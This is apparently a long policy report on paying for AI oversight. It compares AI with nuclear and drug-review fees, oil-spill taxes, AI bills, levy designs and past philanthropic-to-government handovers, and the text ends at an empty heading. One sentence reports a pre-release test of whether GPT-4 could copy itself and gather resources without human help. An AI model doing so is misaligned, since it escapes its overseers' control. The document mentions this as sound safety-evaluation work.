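| Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund | Refiners and importers | Congress | A trust fund at the Treasury | Mainly the Coast Guard |
| INPO dues | Nuclear operators | INPO and its members | INPO | INPO |

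### Fees for nuclear inspection

The NRC sets its fees by subtracting from its budget the cost of the work that Congress wants taxpayers to fund, such as preparing rules for new types of reactor, and charging licence holders for the rest. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees* puts the fiscal 2026 budget at $971.5 million, of which fees cover $818.8 million, or 84 per cent.

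A company that requests a specific service from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), such as a review of a reactor design, pays for the staff hours. The agency expects $188.2 million from these service fees. Annual fees, which do not depend on what inspectors find, make up the rest of its fee income, according to the NRC's *Fee Schedules* (2026). Each operating power reactor owes about $5.55 million a year, while a firm that X-rays welds with radioactive sources owes $34,300.

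But the NRC still has a stake in the size of the industry. The United States has about 95 power reactors. If ten closed and the cost of regulating reactors stayed the same, the fee for each remaining reactor would rise by about 12 per cent, and the owners would have a good reason to lobby Congress for a smaller regulator.

In June 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put fixed caps on many of its service fees to make companies' costs more predictable, according to *NRC Finalizes Fee Rule to Increase Cost Certainty* (2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that generally supports fee reform, had asked the agency to exempt licensing decisions that need a final safety evaluation, and its *NIA Public Comments* disputed that caps would make the agency more efficient. A cap does not reduce the work a difficult review requires. If a review costs more than the cap, the NRC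 has to find the money elsewhere or cut the review short.

### Drug-review deadlines

Before 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often took two years or more to review a new drug. That year Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), which charges companies a fee with each application and an annual fee for drugs already on sale. The FDA uses the money to hire reviewers, and in return it promises to decide most applications by a deadline, typically ten months for an ordinary drug and six for an urgent one.

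The law expires every five years. American Action Forum's *Primer* describes how the FDA and the industry prepare its renewal:

1. The FDA holds public meetings to identify needs.
2. It negotiates a draft "commitment letter" with the industry, covering deadlines and other goals.
3. It invites public comment and sends the agreement to Congress.
4. Congress passes a new law that lets the FDA collect the fees.

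The FDA may collect fees only if Congress also keeps appropriating a set minimum of public money, so legislators cannot use the fees as an excuse to withdraw that money.

The weakness is in how the terms are negotiated. Orelli (2026) reported in *BIO 2026* that the FDA and the industry needed 127 sessions to agree on terms for the five years after the current law expires in September 2027. Patient and consumer groups had had seven meetings by the time the talks closed. At the sixth, according to FDA minutes (2026), they asked for independent researchers to have access to data and raised concerns about public health outcomes. The FDA used the seventh, which lasted half an hour, to confirm that the negotiations were over (FDA, 2026).

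The FDA had wanted to charge drug companies $10 million for running the first human trials of a drug overseas. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reported in April that the companies appeared to have negotiated this penalty into a $2 million discount for running such trials in the United States.

Deadlines may also reduce safety. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA officials disputed some of the data. An AI regulator would probably face even more pressure to meet deadlines, because a few weeks' delay matters more to a company that releases several models a year. It would need the right to extend a review when a test result is alarming. The draft drug agreement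 for 2028 to 2032 includes a discretionary one-time extension, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

### Oil taxes that lapse

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund provides money for the Coast Guard to respond to an oil spill before anyone knows who will pay, and compensates for certain damage. A tax of 9 cents a barrel funded it until the end of 2025. Refinery operators paid the tax on crude oil they received, and importers paid it on petroleum products, according to NEFI's *Oil Spill Tax To Expire December 31, 2025* (2025). The tax raised about $500 million a year, according to Planetizen's *Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Reenacted* (2018).

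Some companies that create the risk don't pay the tax. Argus Media reported that cargo ship operators had the fund's protection without paying into it, and that oil from oil sands was exempt. Refiners and importers usually pass the cost of the tax on to customers.

Congress has also let the tax lapse repeatedly, most seriously from 1994 to 2006. It lapsed again on 31 December 2025 (IRS, 2026), and Congress had not revived it by March 2026. For now this does little harm, because the fund held about 19 years of tax revenue at the end of fiscal 2024. Its balance was then $9.6 billion, up from $485 million in 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025).

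The Superfund, which cleans up abandoned toxic sites, had no such cushion. Its taxes on oil and chemicals lapsed in 1995, its balance ran down, and general taxpayers took over most of the cost of sites where no polluter could pay. The petroleum tax returned in 2023, with no end date and a rate that rises with inflation. The rate for 2026 is 18 cents a barrel, according to KPMG's *“Oil spill tax” imposed under section 4611 expired on December 31, 2025* (2026).

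### Operators who inspect one another

Nuclear operators founded INPO in 1979, the year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They fund it through dues and lend it staff. Its teams visit each plant about every two years, grade it and report to the operator's chief executive. Chief executives also hear how their peers have done, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

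The nuclear industry controls the funding of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), yet INPO has put real pressure on its members. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argues that operators policed one another because an accident at any plant could ruin them all. He also thinks INPO needed the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty, and INPO then helped force out the company's leaders.

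INPO does not publish its grades, so outsiders cannot tell how strict it is. It also misses problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up for years while both INPO and the NRC were overseeing the plant.

AI companies would find mutual inspection harder than nuclear utilities did. Most American utilities served separate territories, so a visiting engineer was not working for a competitor. An AI company would be showing an unreleased model to a rival, and no federal agency could shut the company down for ignoring the inspectors, as the NRC can shut down a nuclear plant.

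### A charge in New York law

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large AI developers to share the full cost of administering it. Large developers are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and its amendments in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

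New York's Department of Financial Services will work out each company's share, collect the money and spend it on a new AI office. The department already gets its entire budget from the firms it regulates. A developer that does not pay is barred from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. The act requires "pro rata" shares but does not specify whether the department should base them on revenue, computing power or something else.

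The new office will receive reports of safety incidents and summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. The act does not require the office to test models, so the charge may be small. California's SB 53, which the New York amendments largely follow, has no such charge.

No federal law imposes such a fee either. In July 2026 Obernolte, Trahan and four other representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would charge large developers a fee, but only enough to run a public register of them. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

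The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would leave companies to pay for most of the scrutiny directly. A large developer would hire its own auditor every year. The auditor's pay could not depend on the result, and neither side could own a stake in the other. The very largest developers would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. These rules are sensible, but an auditor that wants next year's contract would still have a reason to be lenient.

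The bill would also block states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), its sponsors aim this partly at New York's RAISE Act. If the bill passes, New York could have to stop most of the work that its charge pays for.

### Other proposals

A common pool would deal with the auditor's conflict of interest. Every developer would pay into it, and a public body would choose and pay the auditor, much as in an experiment with pollution auditors in India. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Deborah Raji and colleagues draw on audits in finance, health and environmental protection to argue that AI audits will achieve little without careful design of this kind.

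Fees for compulsory AI testing would follow the FDA's example. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a powerful American AI regulator, cites the fees that makers of generic drugs pay. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed compulsory testing by the Department of Energy before AI systems are released. Congress could charge a fee for those tests.

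The European Union already charges the largest online platforms for their supervision. Together they owed €58.2 million for 2025, europe.pub reported, and Meta, TikTok and Google have brought five court cases over the fees. No platform pays more than 0.05 per cent of its worldwide profit. That cap would be a poor model for AI, because a developer that made a loss would pay nothing.

Most proposals for a levy on AI revenue have purposes other than paying for oversight. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, suggested a levy of 1 to 1.5 per cent on revenue from AI models in Europe, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Mistral's CEO Proposes a European Revenue Levy on AI to Compensate Creators*. The money would support cultural industries, and AI companies would get legal certainty over copyright in exchange. In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic floated a charge of about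 3 per cent, with the government redistributing the money as AI displaced workers. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider taxes on computing power as a way to fund general government spending if wages shrink.

Compulsory insurance would charge riskier developers more. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from AI* (2024), proposes combining it with punitive damages for near misses, when a company can still afford to pay. But private insurers have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base premiums, so Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes making the government the insurer. The government would survey experts to estimate each developer's risk, set fees accordingly and spend some of the proceeds on safety research. Of all these proposals, this one would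 provide the most funding for safety research, but its fees would rest on expert guesses that companies would surely contest.

### The rate that would raise $100 million

A draft federal bill would give CAISI, the American AI center, $100 million a year, according to the Cato Institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* estimates that the center has about $15 million this year, counting half of a two-year government loan.

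Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) puts planned capital spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. A levy raising $100 million from this combined $740 billion would have a rate of 0.0135 per cent, or $135 for every million dollars spent. Amazon would owe $29.7 million, Alphabet $27.7 million, Microsoft $23.0 million and Meta $19.6 million. Raising as much as the NRC collects would still require a rate of only 0.11 per cent.

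The companies would hardly notice the cost, but capital spending is an awkward basis for a fee because it includes Amazon's warehouses, and because the center's income would halve if that spending fell by half. The NRC avoids the second problem by starting from its budget and dividing it among the payers.

### Who would escape

Anthropic rents most of its computing power, so it would pay a levy on capital spending only indirectly, through slightly higher rental prices. It would pay a levy on revenue directly. A 1 per cent levy on its $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 would have raised $163 million.

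Foreign developers would avoid a levy on American data centres unless they rented space in them. One possible remedy is to charge foreign companies on what they sell in the country, as Mensch's levy would in Europe. The oil tax is similar, since importers pay it at the same rate as domestic refiners. But there is no sale to charge when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), because anyone can download them for free and run the model on their own machines. A levy on computing power could reach the cloud companies that host such models, but it would also fall on weather forecasters who use the same chips.

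New York's definition of deployment covers making a model available for copying, so it seems to include published weights. The state could still struggle to collect from a Chinese company with no office or assets there, and a developer with less than $500 million in revenue owes nothing, however capable its model is. The FRONTIER Act sets a lower revenue threshold, $50 million over three years, for companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in that time. A laboratory that raised billions from investors but released no models and sold nothing would fall below both revenue thresholds. To charge such a laboratory, a legislature would have to base the fee on development spending alone.

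## Programmes that philanthropists started and governments took over

Legislatures rarely create a levy or an agency for a danger that nobody has studied. Philanthropists have sometimes paid for the early studies, and governments have then taken over the work. A full handover has four steps:

1. A donor pays for research on a danger that no public body is handling well.
2. A pilot project shows that someone can reduce the danger, and roughly what that costs.
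3. Officials or legislators adopt the idea.
4. A public budget replaces the grant.

Few programmes go through all four. Donors can also take credit for a public programme that was coming anyway, so their achievement depends on what the government would have done without them.

### A study of Soviet nuclear weapons

In 1983 Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation that the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie set up in 1911, began funding research on how to avoid nuclear war, according to its *Investments in Nuclear Security* (2012). It also supported contacts between American and Soviet experts. The MacArthur Foundation funded similar work, including through a $5 million grant in 1989 to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

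By 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart, and it had about 27,000 nuclear weapons. Senator Sam Nunn met its president, Mikhail Gorbachev, soon after a failed coup that August, and came home convinced that the United States had to help keep the weapons under control. He and Representative Les Aspin proposed humanitarian aid and help with weapons security. Many members of Congress objected to sending aid abroad while Americans were struggling, and Nunn and Aspin withdrew the plan on 13 November.

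With Carnegie's support, Ashton Carter and colleagues at Harvard had just finished a six-month study of how control over the Soviet weapons could break down. On 19 November Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter to a meeting with Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar. Carter presented the findings, then drafted a bill with three Senate aides. Two days later he briefed 16 senators. The Senate approved the plan by 86 votes to 8 on 25 November, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December. The law let the Pentagon spend up to $500 million of its budget helping the Soviet Union, mainly to secure and destroy weapons. By Lugar's count, the Nunn-Lugar programme had eliminated 7,514 warheads by December 2009.

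Carnegie Corporation of New York credits the Harvard study with leading to the law. Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, points out that the failure of the Nunn-Aspin plan offers a rough test of that claim, because the same Senate accepted much of the plan within two weeks, after hearing Carter. But other things had changed too. Lugar, a Republican, had joined Nunn, a Democrat. Senators were now presenting a narrower plan as a national security measure instead of foreign aid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Funds Sought to Control Soviet ‘Loose Nukes’*. Soviet officials had come to Washington to ask for help, and Nunn's own staff was working on a similar scheme.

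Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar law without the study, but almost certainly later. The Soviet Union dissolved two weeks after Bush signed the law, so a delay of even a few months could have mattered a great deal.

The foundations had spent years paying for a group of experts who knew both the subject and the senators, though nobody ran a pilot. William Perry of Stanford, who was at the November meeting, later became defence secretary, and Carter became the Pentagon official responsible for the programme.

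### Uranium in Belgrade

After leaving the Senate, Nunn founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) with the media owner Ted Turner in January 2001. One of its first concerns was a research institute at Vinca, outside Belgrade, where a few armed guards protected 48 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. That was barely enough for one crude bomb, or for two and a half more sophisticated ones. American officials had known about the uranium since the mid-1990s.

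Yugoslavia would give up the uranium only if someone also helped it deal with 2.4 tonnes of radioactive spent fuel. The State Department said it had no legal authority to pay for that. According to *Project Vinca* (Bleek, 2003), Debra Cagan, the official behind the operation, asked NTI for $5 million in July 2001 and wanted a commitment within a week. In February 2002 American negotiators went to Belgrade with orders not to mention NTI's money, and the talks stalled after two days. An NTI vice-president arrived a few days later and got an agreement in principle.

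On 22 August 2002, 1,200 guards and two decoy convoys protected the uranium on its way to Belgrade airport, and a plane then flew it to Russia. UPI (2002) reported that the State Department had spent nearly $3 million and had called NTI's donation "key to the project's success".

According to NTI (2002), Nunn believed the project would not have gone ahead without NTI's money. He was not a neutral source, but the stalled talks support his view, at least for that year. State Department officials later told Bleek that the department had a nonproliferation fund it could use regardless of any law that stood in the way, but they hadn't wanted to spend the fund's small budget on cleaning up spent fuel or to set a precedent. One official thought the government could "absolutely" have done the job itself, but probably not in time.

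The donation therefore saved time, but it also made it easier for officials to leave the rules as they were. At a meeting with congressional staff that autumn, senior officials insisted they already had all the money and authority they needed. Such statements made it harder for NTI to persuade Congress to clarify the law.

The US government then paid for a similar removal from Romania in September 2003. In May 2004 the Energy Department launched a worldwide programme to secure and remove such material, with more than $450 million planned, according to the department's nuclear security agency (NNSA 2004). The programme removed Vinca's spent fuel in 2010. *Statement by Sam Nunn on Removal of All Highly Enriched Uranium* describes NTI as a contributing partner "every step of the way".

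The United States would probably have started such a programme anyway. It had removed uranium from Kazakhstan in 1994 and from Georgia in 1998 without NTI, and had been negotiating with Russia over the remaining Soviet-built reactors since 1999. The Vinca pilot mainly showed that negotiators needed to be free to offer each country what it wanted in return.

### Buffett's conditional $50 million

NTI also wanted to create an international reserve of reactor fuel. A country that fears losing its foreign supplier may build its own enrichment plant, which could also make material for bombs. The reserve would give such a country less reason to build a plant.

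In September 2006 Nunn offered the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett towards a fuel bank estimated to cost $150 million. According to NTI's *The IAEA LEU Bank* (2017), the offer required member states to add $100 million within two years and the IAEA to approve the bank. Nunn had suggested that governments match Buffett's money one to one, but Buffett insisted on two to one. He later extended the deadline three times, by a year each time.

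The United States promised just under $50 million, the European Union up to €24.4 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. Kuwait's pledge in March 2009 met the target and brought the total to about $157 million, according to NTI's *Warren E. Buffett*. The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. Kazakhstan offered a site, but the two sides did not sign an agreement until 2015. The bank began operating in October 2019, 13 years after Buffett's offer.

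Governments had discussed international fuel supplies for decades without acting, so Buffett's offer probably caused the bank to exist. The bank's effect on the spread of enrichment is less certain. Russia keeps a guaranteed reserve, Britain led a separate scheme to guarantee supply, and the United States also has a reserve, as the IAEA notes. A country worried about its fuel supply would therefore have had other options without the bank. Countries can also use the bank without giving up their right to enrich uranium.

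### A telescope too expensive for donors

The B612 Foundation, a nonprofit then led by the former astronaut Ed Lu, tried to fund an entire public task itself. In 2012 it announced Sentinel, a space telescope that would search for the asteroids Congress had told NASA to find. Motherboard's *NASA Has Cut Off the Group That Wants to Save Us* put the cost at $450 million. SpaceNews reported that NASA offered no cash under its agreement with B612. According to Scientific American, NASA did promise technical help worth roughly $30 million if B612 met certain milestones.

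B612 hoped to raise $30 million to $40 million a year, but it raised about $1.2 million in 2012 and $1.6 million in 2013, according to Scientific American. At the 2013 rate, it would have needed about 280 years to pay for Sentinel. NASA ended its agreement with B612 in August 2015 because B612 had missed its milestones. NASA then chose a telescope from its own Jet Propulsion Laboratory for further study, according to NASA Watch's *NASA Cancels B612 Sentinel Agreement and Then Picks JPL NEOCam*. That project became NEO Surveyor.

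B612's money seems to have had little to do with NASA's decision. Astronomers had proposed NEOCam years before B612 announced Sentinel, and NASA's asteroid budget had already grown from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014. The promise of a private telescope may have given NASA a reason to wait. When Congress pressed NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, about asteroid detection in 2013, he said B612 was "doing what we need to do". But B612 was not the main obstacle. NASA's own telescope was still in the earliest stage of planning five years after B612 dropped out, according to Dreier (2020) of The Planetary Society.

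B612 eventually gave up Sentinel and turned to software that finds asteroids in existing telescope images, which a small charity can afford.

### What happened when MacArthur left

A government can take over a programme without taking over the research that led to it. In July 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, then the largest philanthropic funder of work on nuclear weapons, announced that it would leave the field after a last round of grants worth about $30 million. It had aimed to reduce the world's stocks of material for bombs, and an outside evaluation had found that it was unlikely to succeed.

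Some nuclear security research groups had relied on the MacArthur Foundation for more than half of their income. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, estimated that MacArthur's exit cut philanthropic funding for nuclear security by about a third, from $47 million a year to $32 million. Longview Philanthropy later opened a fund for nuclear weapons policy, so the field now depends partly on a donor network that also supports AI safety.

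The American programmes that secure and remove uranium continued because Congress was paying more than $2 billion a year for nuclear nonproliferation. The people who lost funding were those who, like Carter in 1991, study a danger from outside government and have a proposal ready when officials want one. Some of them also criticise official policy, so a government is unlikely to replace the donor. AI safety would have the same funding gap if governments took over model testing and philanthropists then left.

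### From the first AI grants to public institutes

Philanthropists began making large AI safety grants in 2015. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, and what is now Coefficient Giving started funding research in the field, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). That year the institute awarded about $7 million, some of it from Coefficient, to 37 research projects.

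Donors also first funded OpenAI, which Musk and others founded in 2015 as a nonprofit. They gave it about $137 million over its first four years, roughly a third of it from Musk, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. In 2019 OpenAI restructured so that it could take money from investors. Investors took over from the donors because OpenAI's research, unlike Vinca's spent fuel, could earn a profit.

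The testing of AI models came closer to a full handover from philanthropists to governments. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a small donor-funded group called the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. It could not, but the test showed that a third party could check a model for dangerous abilities before its release. In September 2023 the British government's AI taskforce named the group's testing team as a partner. That November Britain announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own institute.

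Britain would probably have created a testing body without the philanthropists. ChatGPT had alarmed ministers, and the heads of three leading AI companies had visited Downing Street. But their grants made it easier to staff the body quickly. Jade Leung co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that Coefficient supported, then worked at OpenAI before becoming the British institute's chief technology officer. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024.

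The US National Science Foundation (NSF) took a smaller step in 2023, when it opened the research programme Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Coefficient's $5 million came with $15 million of public money, a better ratio than Buffett got from the fuel bank's donors. But the NSF was already spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on AI and could have paid for the whole programme, so Coefficient's contribution probably affected the choice of subject more than the amount of research. The $20 million was a fixed sum, with no guarantee that public money would continue after it ran out.

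The last step of the handover has not happened in AI safety. Coefficient has kept increasing its grants since the public institutes opened.

### Donor-paid staff in Washington

Coefficient also helped pay for people inside the American government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which began with Coefficient's money, pays technology experts to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A 1970 law lets agencies borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits, and Congress also accepts fellows paid by outside organisations. Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) that Horizon fellows were working on AI at the defence, homeland security and state departments, and for congressional committees.

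Critics thought the network was steering officials towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also suspected that the rules it preferred, such as licences for advanced models, would protect the leading companies from competitors. Moskovitz had invested in one of them, Anthropic.

Horizon said in its defence that it had no policy agenda and that the host offices chose and supervised the fellows. Few congressional aides had technical training, and government salaries could not compete with those at AI companies. The practice was also old. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run a fellowship that brings scientists into Congress since 1973, and scientific societies pay for many of the places.

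The shortage of expertise explains why offices accepted the fellows, but not why a single donor should have so much influence over the choice of candidates. A donor can affect policy by paying for people who already share its concerns, without giving them instructions. Bordelon showed that the network had access to policymakers, but this does not prove that fellows acted on a donor's orders.

Carnegie had similar access in 1991, when Carter, a scholar it supported, helped draft a law that he later administered. But the senators could compare Carter's warning with what their own staff and Soviet officials told them, and the law did not regulate any American company. In AI, Coefficient supports so much of the outside expertise that an official looking for a second opinion may get it from another of its grantees.

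Public bodies have limited donors' influence before. The IAEA used to refuse private money for fear of undue influence, and it alone decided who could use Buffett's fuel bank. The State Department refused to tie NTI's donation formally to the removal of the uranium, so NTI and Yugoslavia signed separate papers. Congress could similarly limit donors' influence in AI by paying for technical fellows itself and choosing them through an open competition.

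### The conditions for a handover

Governments took over programmes most readily when the task was clear and officials could estimate its cost, as with destroying a missile, flying 48 kilograms of uranium to Russia or filling a warehouse with reactor fuel. Officials can also estimate the cost of a set of tests on an AI model, but nobody has established how much testing would make a model safe enough.

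The nuclear projects also had well-placed supporters in government. Nunn chaired the Senate's armed services committee, and the deputy secretary of state backed Cagan. Sunak gave AI safety similar support in Britain. In the United States, Obernolte has a bill for the AI center but has not yet secured the larger budget he wants.

AI safety has experts ready to help, largely because donors have paid for a decade of research and training. But AI companies want to hire the same people at salaries no government would match, whereas Carter and Perry had no such offers from an industry their programme was meant to oversee.

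The biggest difference from AI is that no company was going to secure Soviet warheads. Once Congress accepted that the warheads threatened Americans, it had to either spend public money or leave the danger in place. With AI, a government can tell itself that the developers are already dealing with the problem, much as Bolden could point to B612. Donors could make their grants conditional on governments contributing by a deadline, as Buffett did, but that worked because enough governments wanted the fuel bank. A government content to leave safety to the companies would lose little by letting such an offer expire.

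Events also helped the nuclear programmes, though not always immediately. The coup in Moscow gave Nunn an argument for acting quickly. The attacks of September 2001 made unguarded uranium look much more dangerous, but they delayed the Vinca project for months because Cagan had to work on the war in Afghanistan.

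## How disasters and near misses create public budgets

Political scientists use the term "focusing events" for sudden, visible disasters or near misses, such as the Moscow coup, that put a problem on the political agenda. Some lead to new agencies and billions of dollars in funding, but others lead to little more than a hearing.

### Why some events change policy

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon drew on nearly 250 interviews with people working on American health and transport policy. He concluded that a government is most likely to act when officials see a condition as a problem, specialists have a workable solution, and the political mood is favourable, perhaps after an election. Kingdon called this a policy window. It usually closes quickly, so somebody has to have a proposal ready, as Ashton Carter did in November 1991.

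Kingdon thought a disaster usually couldn't do this alone, and that it mostly strengthened a worry officials already had. He also found that crises influenced transport policy more than health policy, partly because a plane crash is public and kills many people in one place.

In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland studied the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, rare and harmful, and that the public and officials learn of at about the same time. After earthquakes, seismologists and engineers came to Congress with proposals for reducing future damage. Hurricanes had no comparable group of experts, so members of Congress talked mostly about relief for the victims. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock over who should pay for spills, and Congress passed a law the next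 year. The Three Mile Island accident mainly intensified an existing fight between supporters and opponents of nuclear power.

Birkland's later article, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), attributes much of this variation to how the people who work on each problem are organised. AI safety has experts with proposals, as earthquake policy did, but also an industry with a lot of money at stake, as nuclear policy did.

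### Asteroids: new goals first, money later

The modern case for an asteroid search dates from 1980, when the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs. Their evidence was a thin layer of clay rich in iridium, a metal much more common in asteroids than in the Earth's crust. The geologist Eugene Shoemaker held a workshop on searching for such objects the next year, but governments did little. In 1989 an asteroid came within twice the Moon's distance from Earth, and astronomers noticed it only after it had passed. According to NASA Ames, Representative George Brown then led an effort in Congress to ask NASA for a study.

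A NASA committee under the astronomer David Morrison finished that study, *The Spaceguard Survey*, in 1992. It proposed six new telescopes, costing about $50 million to build and $10 million to $15 million a year to run, according to Landis, Johnson and Fast in *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*. At the time, the worldwide search employed the equivalent of fewer than a dozen full-time people. Nobody built the network. In *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, Morrison (2002) recalled very little support outside the House science committee.

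In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth. That same week, the House committee asked NASA for a plan to complete the search within ten years. Shoemaker, who had helped discover the comet, led a second committee, which proposed a cheaper system costing about $60 million over 15 years. According to Morrison (2000) in *NEO News*, NASA in effect rejected the plan in 1995.

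Three years later there was still no proper survey. In *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, Chapman (1998) told Congress that at the current pace it would take nearly a century to find 90 per cent of the kilometre-sized objects. One of the main search projects got only about a quarter of its money from NASA and most of the rest from private donors. But public interest was high, as astronomers had briefly warned in March 1998 that an asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, and the disaster film *Deep Impact* had just opened. At the May hearing where Chapman testified, NASA committed to finding the 90 per cent within ten years and to spending about $3.5 million a year.

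The comet helped put the target on the agenda, but the money came four years later. It amounted to $17.5 million over five years, less than the $24 million Shoemaker's committee had wanted for the same period. NASA saved money by refurbishing old telescopes, and it reached the target at the end of 2010, about two and a half years late.

The next target followed a similar course. In 2003 a NASA team recommended searching for objects of at least 140 metres. In December 2004 astronomers briefly put the chance of the asteroid Apophis hitting the Earth in 2029 at nearly 3 per cent. Congress adopted the 140-metre target in 2005 but did not provide the money to meet it. The scare may have helped the law to pass, but the NASA team had already proposed the target.

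Funding for NASA's asteroid search rose sharply only when the search suited the agency's other plans. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) shows that the White House raised its request for the search from $3.8 million to $20.8 million for fiscal 2011. The White House had just cancelled a return to the Moon and wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid instead, so NASA needed to find a suitable one. Actual spending reached $20.4 million in 2012 and doubled to $40.5 million in 2014, when NASA was planning to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon.

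Dreier points out that the White House had settled its request for that second increase before the Chelyabinsk explosion of February 2013, so the explosion didn't prompt the request. The budget grew to about $150 million in 2019, largely because of the DART deflection mission. Dreier suspects that Congress was keen on DART partly because the Maryland laboratory that managed it needed a new planetary project.

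Timing does not prove why officials acted. The National Research Council had also published its report on the search in 2010, just before the first big budget increase, and Chelyabinsk may have made it easier to create the planetary defence office in 2016. Even so, the near misses affected NASA's legal duties much more clearly than its budget.

### Anthrax and Ebola

Funding came much faster after the anthrax letters. In September and October 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The health department's spending on bioterrorism rose from about $300 million in fiscal 2001 to about $3 billion in fiscal 2002. Biodefence research at the National Institutes of Health grew from roughly $50 million to $1.6 billion between 2001 and 2003, and Congress funded Project BioShield soon afterwards.

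Officials had much of the plan before the anthrax letters were sent. The US government had begun stockpiling medicines in 1999. In 2000 it ordered 40 million doses of a new smallpox vaccine, and Congress passed a law to strengthen public health services against bioterrorism. In June 2001, former officials acted out a smallpox attack in an exercise called Dark Winter, with Sam Nunn playing the president. After the letters, the government sped up the vaccine work and ordered another 155 million doses. It would probably have bought some of this anyway, but much more slowly.

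The anthrax letters came only weeks after the attacks of 11 September, so nobody can separate their effects. Together they gave politicians several reasons to act that an asteroid scare does not, including real deaths, a human enemy, and members of Congress among the targets.

The Ebola epidemic of 2014 also led to funding quickly, but attention soon faded. In December, 11 weeks after doctors diagnosed the first case in the United States, Congress appropriated $5.4 billion in emergency funds. Some of this paid for a plan to help poorer countries detect outbreaks. The Obama administration had launched the plan a month before the world learned of the epidemic. In February 2016 the White House asked for $1.9 billion to fight the Zika virus. Congress took until late September to provide $1.1 billion, so in the meantime the administration redirected about $500 million of the Ebola money. By early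 2018 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was preparing to cut its outbreak work from 49 countries to 10 as the emergency money ran out.

### ChatGPT and the Bletchley summit

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 opened a policy window, although it doesn't meet Birkland's definition because it was not a disaster. In April 2023, six months before the Bletchley summit, the British government set aside £100 million for an AI taskforce. The taskforce therefore had funding before the summit, where it was renamed the AI Safety Institute and gained an international audience. The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union signed at the summit did not commit them to any spending.

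The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT's release led the European Parliament to add duties for the developers of the large models behind such products. The United States created its own small institute by executive action.

### The AI incidents of 2026

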